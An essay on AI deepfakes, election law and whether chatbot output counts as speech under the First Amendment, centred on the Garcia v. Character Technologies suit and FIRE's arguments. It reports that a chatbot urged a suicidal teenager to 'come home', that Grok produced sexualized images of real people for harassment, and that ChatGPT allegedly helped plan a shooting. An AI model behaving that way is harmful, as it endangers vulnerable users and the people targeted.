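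Regulators acted under existing law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, ruled within weeks that cloned voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 statute on robocalls. It later fined Kramer $6 million for using false caller ID to disguise where the calls came from, and the fine would have been the same for a recording of a human impersonator. A telephone company that had carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC would have had no case if Kramer had posted the audio on social media.

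New Hampshire lost its criminal case against Kramer. It charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so it is unclear which argument persuaded this one. None of the arguments depended on the use of AI, so a law written for deepfakes might have failed before the same jury.

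The call also shows how hard it is to apply Cohn's distinction between voting procedure and political debate. Prosecutors interpreted the message as falsely suggesting that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. But the message did not say so outright, and advice to stay home on primary day can be an ordinary political opinion.

The other test is a prosecution Cohn cited in 2023 as proof that the government could already punish lies about voting procedure. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images made to look like Hillary Clinton ads, which told her supporters they could vote by text. People sent texts from at least 4,900 phone numbers. A jury convicted him in 2023 under a Reconstruction-era civil rights law, and he received a seven-month sentence.

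The federal appeals court in New York threw out Mackey's conviction in July 2025 because the old statute punishes only conspiracies and prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined one. They had shown that other people discussed the plan in private online groups, but not that he had read those messages. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protected his posts, so the ruling does not undercut Cohn's view that government may ban such lies. Cohn's September 2023 view that existing statutes already covered them looks weaker, because the conspiracy statute does not cover a person who acts alone. The technology-neutral ban he proposed that November would close that gap if it covered people acting alone.

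### Sexual deepfakes

The strongest case against relying on older law comes from sexual deepfakes. In December 2025 Grok began producing far more explicit images of real people than most AI models would. Users could upload someone's photograph, have the clothes replaced with a transparent bikini, and have the image posted directly in a reply to the person they wanted to harass (DiResta and Szóka 2026). DiResta and TechFreedom founder Szóka argue that talk of free speech was obscuring the ethical responsibility for real harm.

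FIRE answered that existing law offers remedies, including private claims for defamation, invasion of privacy, misuse of a person's likeness and intentional infliction of emotional distress. It also noted that federal criminal law prohibits sexual abuse images of actual children, including those made with AI.

Defamation and false light claims depend on viewers believing something untrue, so they fail against a common kind of sexual deepfake, one that the maker labels as fake or posts where everyone knows it is fake. The woman it shows is still humiliated, and counterspeech can't help her because viewers already know the video is fake. A claim for emotional distress fits better, since it requires outrageous conduct and severe suffering. But she may be unable to find an anonymous maker to sue, and Section 230 usually protects the site that hosts the clip.

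All fifty states now criminalize sharing intimate images without consent, but the limits of the law are unclear when AI has generated the image, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026).

Congress responded with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether they are real photographs or realistic AI fakes. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The Act therefore punishes an injury to a particular person, unlike the Stolen Valor Act, which punished a lie alone. Labeling a fake does not undo that injury, but a defendant might argue that a prominent label makes the image distinguishable from a real photograph, and so not a fake under the Act's definition.

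The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which helps victims who cannot identify the maker. Because this requirement is federal law, it avoids the conflict with Section 230 that defeated AB 2655. Rosen (2025) points out that it does not let victims sue anyone.

Civil liberties groups objected mainly to the removal rule. Tech Policy Press' *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns as TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes* reports their fear that it will lead platforms to censor lawful speech, including legal pornography. Their fear is reasonable, because a platform risks a federal penalty for ignoring a valid request but no penalty for deleting a lawful image in good faith. This is a good argument for penalizing false requests and letting users appeal, but not against the criminal ban.

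Minnesota has gone further and made technology companies liable if they let users create nude images of real people. The legislature passed the ban in May 2026 with one vote against. Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued in late July, days before the law took effect. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The lawsuit continues, according to *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (MPR News, 2026). A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought the state had a stronger case than California, because intimate images are much further from protected political speech than a video mocking a candidate.

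## 2025 and 2026, the dispute over whether chatbot output is speech

The election cases concerned people who had decided what they wanted to say. Christopher Kohls wanted to mock Kamala Harris and used AI for the voice. Chatbots raise a harder question because nobody may have chosen the exact words. A user types a message, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind most chatbots, generates a reply that neither the user nor the developer has seen before. Cohn's 2023 premise, that speech made with AI's help is still speech, easily covers Kohls but less clearly covers chatbot output, meaning the text, sound or images that an AI system produces in reply to a user.

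### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One of the first federal judges to consider whether chatbot output is speech did so in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. In April 2023, Setzer began using Character.AI, where people exchange messages with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or historical figures. He fell in love with a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*, and took his own life in February 2024. According to WORLD's *Tragic case asks whether First Amendment covers AI*, he told the chatbot shortly before his death that he wanted to come home to her, and it urged him to do so.

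His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, on claims including negligence and wrongful death. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that listeners have a First Amendment right to receive speech "regardless of its source". The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes that phrase from the company's filings.

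Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of customers. But the company first had to show that the output was speech, and it had relied mostly on comparisons with video game characters and social media. Conway wanted to know how a chatbot shares the features that earned those things protection. The Supreme Court protects video games, for example, because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. She found the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage.

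Conway took her reasoning from Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to show. Barrett agreed, and she saw a human choice behind an algorithm written to remove posts that take a certain position. But she questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform uses an LLM to remove whatever is "hateful" and the LLM determines what that means. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the LLM example.

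Cohn was the only lawyer to sign FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which urged Conway to let the company appeal immediately. He warned that early rulings on a new technology can settle the law for decades, as a 1997 decision did for Section 230. He also objected to Conway's use of Barrett's opinion, correctly noting that Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts that were not before the Court, and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. But Conway had called the opinion instructive, not binding, and she had no binding decision on chatbots to follow.

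Garcia's side replied that the question might be important but would do little to move the case forward, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025). Conway then refused FIRE's brief and all other outside briefs on the appeal, saying they would not help her.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's order. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with several families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Conway's court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

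Cohn's brief describes at length what would follow from a holding that LLM output is not speech. Conway had only declined to decide that question early. The delay still matters, because a company that must litigate for years before learning whether it has a First Amendment defense has a strong reason to settle. A settlement leaves the question open for the next defendant.

### What Cohn said about the case

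Cohn does not claim that chatbots have rights. He noted in the brief that no party in any case FIRE knew of had argued this, so Conway's remark that a chatbot is not a "person" missed the point. He told WORLD that AI is a conduit for human speech and that machines produce what humans code them to produce.

His fullest comments came in July 2025 on FIRE's podcast *So to Speak*, where he appeared with Corbin Barthold, a former colleague at TechFreedom. Cohn was mainly concerned with what a government could do if AI output were not speech. He imagined a student researching human rights abuses during World War II. If the First Amendment did not apply, he saw nothing to stop Congress from forbidding AI models to mention the internment of Japanese Americans. As people came to rely on AI for information, society might forget it had happened. He thought officials could then also ban AI systems from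 criticizing the government or helping challengers run cheap campaigns against incumbents.

These examples are a good argument against a rule that AI output is never speech. They are a weaker argument against Garcia's claims, because she sought damages for a death and was not asking the state to suppress an idea. Cohn's answer was that a precedent applies beyond the case that produced it, so a government with worse motives could use a rule that a court had adopted for a grieving parent.

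He also expected that state laws holding developers liable when AI has discriminatory effects would lead them to remove anything that might create a legal risk, including accurate crime statistics, and that users would get a distorted picture of society as a result. He thought that if every state wrote its own rules, many companies would follow the strictest ones everywhere. He offered no evidence for either prediction, though a company facing open-ended liability has an incentive to be cautious.

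### The user as speaker

Lawyers have offered three reasons why the First Amendment should protect chatbot output: the user speaks through the chatbot, the developer makes expressive choices in building it, and the public has a right to receive information. Cohn's brief relies mainly on the arguments about the user and the developer. Barthold relies on those about the developer and the public, and considers the public's right the strongest.

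Cohn argued that a user guides the conversation with each new request, so the output contains some of the user's expression. He called the result collaborative. FIRE has made a similar argument against state chatbot bills, saying that a person who writes a prompt chooses words to communicate ideas or seek information.

The argument works well when the user adopts the output. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a speech attacking the mayor's housing policy, corrects two paragraphs and reads it at a public meeting. The speech is hers, just as it would be if a friend had drafted it. Cohn also pointed to the 2024 ruling that blocked California's election deepfake law, in which he thought the court implicitly treated AI output as speech. But Kohls, the plaintiff, had adopted his video in the same way, so the ruling offers little guidance on a reply that no human has endorsed.

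Garcia's case was different. Her son's messages to the chatbot were his own speech, but she sued over its replies, and it is hard to see words addressed to him as something he was saying.

Copyright law draws the same distinction between asking for a work and creating it. American copyright requires a human author, and the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users enough control over an AI system's output to qualify as its authors. A critic can fairly ask why output that a user did not author should count as that user's speech.

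The comparison has limits because copyright law determines who owns a work, while the First Amendment limits the government's power to suppress it, even if nobody owns it. A state could not ban a bookshop from selling Shakespeare just because nobody owns the copyright. The lack of a human author weakens the claim that the user is speaking, but it does not show that the government may censor the text.

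### The developer as speaker

Cohn's other main argument is that an LLM "does not spring into existence of its own volition". People choose its training material, reward some kinds of answer and fine-tune the result. He compared this with *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that parade organizers could not be forced to include a group they did not want, because the choice of marchers affects the parade's message. He argued that the choice of training data affects an LLM's message in the same way.

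Conway had some excuse for not addressing this argument, because Character Technologies had raised only its users' rights, as the brief concedes in a footnote.

Barthold (2026) develops the argument further in *AI + 1A* with the example of Google's Gemini, which produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. He says people were angry with Google because they understood that it controlled what Gemini produced, and Google soon changed it. The example also helps the other side. Google paused the feature because the images were inaccurate, which suggests that it had never meant to say what they showed, although its general choices about diversity may have been expressive.

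Barthold replies that protection has never required control over every detail. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion in the library. He thinks that if a human made some choice along the way, a court should ask only whether the end product is expressive. This is a reasonable objection to any test that measures how much choice went into a work. But human choices lie behind every manufactured product, so his rule depends almost entirely on whether the product is expressive, which Conway said the company had not answered.

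Pollock also looked at each canvas before letting it leave the studio, whereas Character Technologies did not read the chatbot's last message to Sewell before Sewell did.

A narrower objection is that only some design choices are expressive. Training a chatbot to refuse racist jokes expresses a position on those jokes, but a developer who decides not to check users' ages may just be saving money. Cohn resists this distinction, and his brief cites several appeals court rulings that protect the process of creating speech as well as the finished work. Those rulings prevent a government from suppressing a film by banning cameras, but they do not make every business decision at a film studio a form of speech.

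Cohn also argued that if LLM output is not speech, it cannot be defamatory, although several people have sued AI companies for defamation over it. This is a strong point against treating the output as mere noise, but it is awkward for developers. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own expression will find it harder to disclaim responsibility when those words are false and damage someone's reputation, or to use Section 230, which covers only other people's speech.

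### The public's right to receive information

Barthold's remaining argument relies on Supreme Court decisions about readers and listeners, so it does not need a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it held that a man could keep obscene films at home and said that the Constitution protects a right to receive information and ideas. Barthold concludes that if Americans may receive propaganda from a hostile government, they may receive answers from an LLM.

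Cohn relies less on this right in his legal argument, although his example of the student who never learns about internment is about a listener.

Matthew Bergman, Garcia's lawyer, told WORLD that the Constitution protects only the speech of sentient human beings. "The First Amendment protects speech, not words," he said. Barthold replies that the Supreme Court has never made protection depend on who wrote a text, and has often treated the public's access to information as valuable in itself. That is right, but the Court has not had to decide whether a human author is necessary. People wrote the propaganda in *Lamont* and made the films in *Stanley*, and Barthold admits that until very recently speech and human beings were more or less inseparable.

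In her order, Conway accepted that users have rights as listeners but still asked whether there was any speech for them to receive. Barthold avoids this question by arguing that the right covers information, whatever its source. He adds that Garcia's own case depended on the power of the chatbot's words, since they could not have influenced her son without conveying something. But an altimeter that shows the wrong height also conveys something to the pilot, and few people would call the reading speech. A better reason for protecting chatbot output is that people use it as they use books and conversation, such as to learn history or work out an opinion. This would justify protecting much of that output without protecting every signal a machine sends.

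Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, takes a similarly moderate position, that the First Amendment protects many chatbot outputs.

### Children

The argument that listeners have a right to decide for themselves is least convincing when the listeners are minors. Joel Thayer argues in the America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) that states may require user accounts, age verification, parental controls and disclosures for chatbots. He notes that a chatbot, unlike a library, can encourage a child to fall in love with it and to hide the conversation from his parents.

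Thayer also argues that chatbots deserve much weaker protection than social media because they respond to individual users and are not "modern public squares". This is the least persuasive part of his case, because the First Amendment protects private conversations as well as speeches to a crowd, and people may tell a chatbot things they would never post publicly.

His argument is stronger when he relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. A similar rule for sexual chatbots would have a good chance of being upheld, and according to Garcia's complaint, several chatbots had sexual conversations with her son. The decision gives less support to age checks on a chatbot that helps with algebra, because it concerned material that children have no right to see.

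Barthold considers most of the current proposals unconstitutional, including bans on AI companions for minors. FIRE has objected to blanket age verification, rigid time limits and mandatory lockouts. A rule that applied only to sexual or romantic role-play with children would avoid many of these objections. But it would still be a content-based restriction, and adults would have to prove their age to use a service that offers such role-play.

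### Liability for speech and for design

A ruling that chatbot output is speech would have made Garcia's case much harder to win, because courts have usually refused to hold publishers, musicians and broadcasters liable for how an audience reacts. Cohn's brief cites a 1979 decision in which a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that television violence had led a boy to commit violence. The ruling would not have decided her case, though, since courts award damages for some speech, such as defamation and fraud. Barthold accepts that a plaintiff might overcome a First Amendment defense by proving that a chatbot had actively facilitated a suicide, but he thinks the standard of proof should be high.

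Under the opposite ruling, Garcia would still have had to prove that the company owed her son a duty of care and that its conduct caused his death. Cohn said on the podcast that most states generally treat suicide as breaking the chain of causation because its causes are so complex. Barthold added that when the boy explicitly mentioned suicide, the chatbot told him not to do it. Conway found the complaint sufficient on duty because it alleged that the company knew the risks when it released the app, but at that stage she had to assume the allegations were true.

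Conway also allowed claims for defective design, provided they arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas it expressed. The two are hard to separate in Garcia's complaints. The app did not confirm users' ages and had no proper way to report problems, and a company could fix both without changing what its chatbots say. Her complaint that users could not exclude indecent content is about content, although a filter that users control is a much milder restriction than a ban. She also objected to the characters' human mannerisms, which the company could fix only by changing how its chatbots talk.

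Cohn and Barthold concentrated on these last complaints. They said on the podcast that plaintiffs in such cases object even to a chatbot saying "um", because it sounds too human. The host, Nico Perrino, compared the design argument to a government's claim that it regulates only the printing press and not the press itself. Barthold agreed, and Cohn offered ink as another example. Their criticism is fair for mannerisms but not for age checks. Barthold accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's data practices and cybersecurity, so he recognizes that some rules for chatbot companies are not rules about speech.

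Plaintiffs continue to bring cases that could require courts to decide whether chatbot output is speech. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the court finds that OpenAI had no duty, it can dismiss the case without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are speech.

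Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states say the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. That claim concerns what OpenAI told its customers, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so the states could win on it even if all of ChatGPT's output is protected speech. In San Francisco, a father whose 15-year-old son died by suicide has brought one of 33 coordinated suits against the company (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

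In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* still found no concrete precedent on whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Meanwhile, Barrett's questions have influenced cases about social media feeds. Barthold thinks judges have wrongly treated those questions as answers, and cites a federal appeals court ruling and a North Carolina decision against TikTok, both from 2025.
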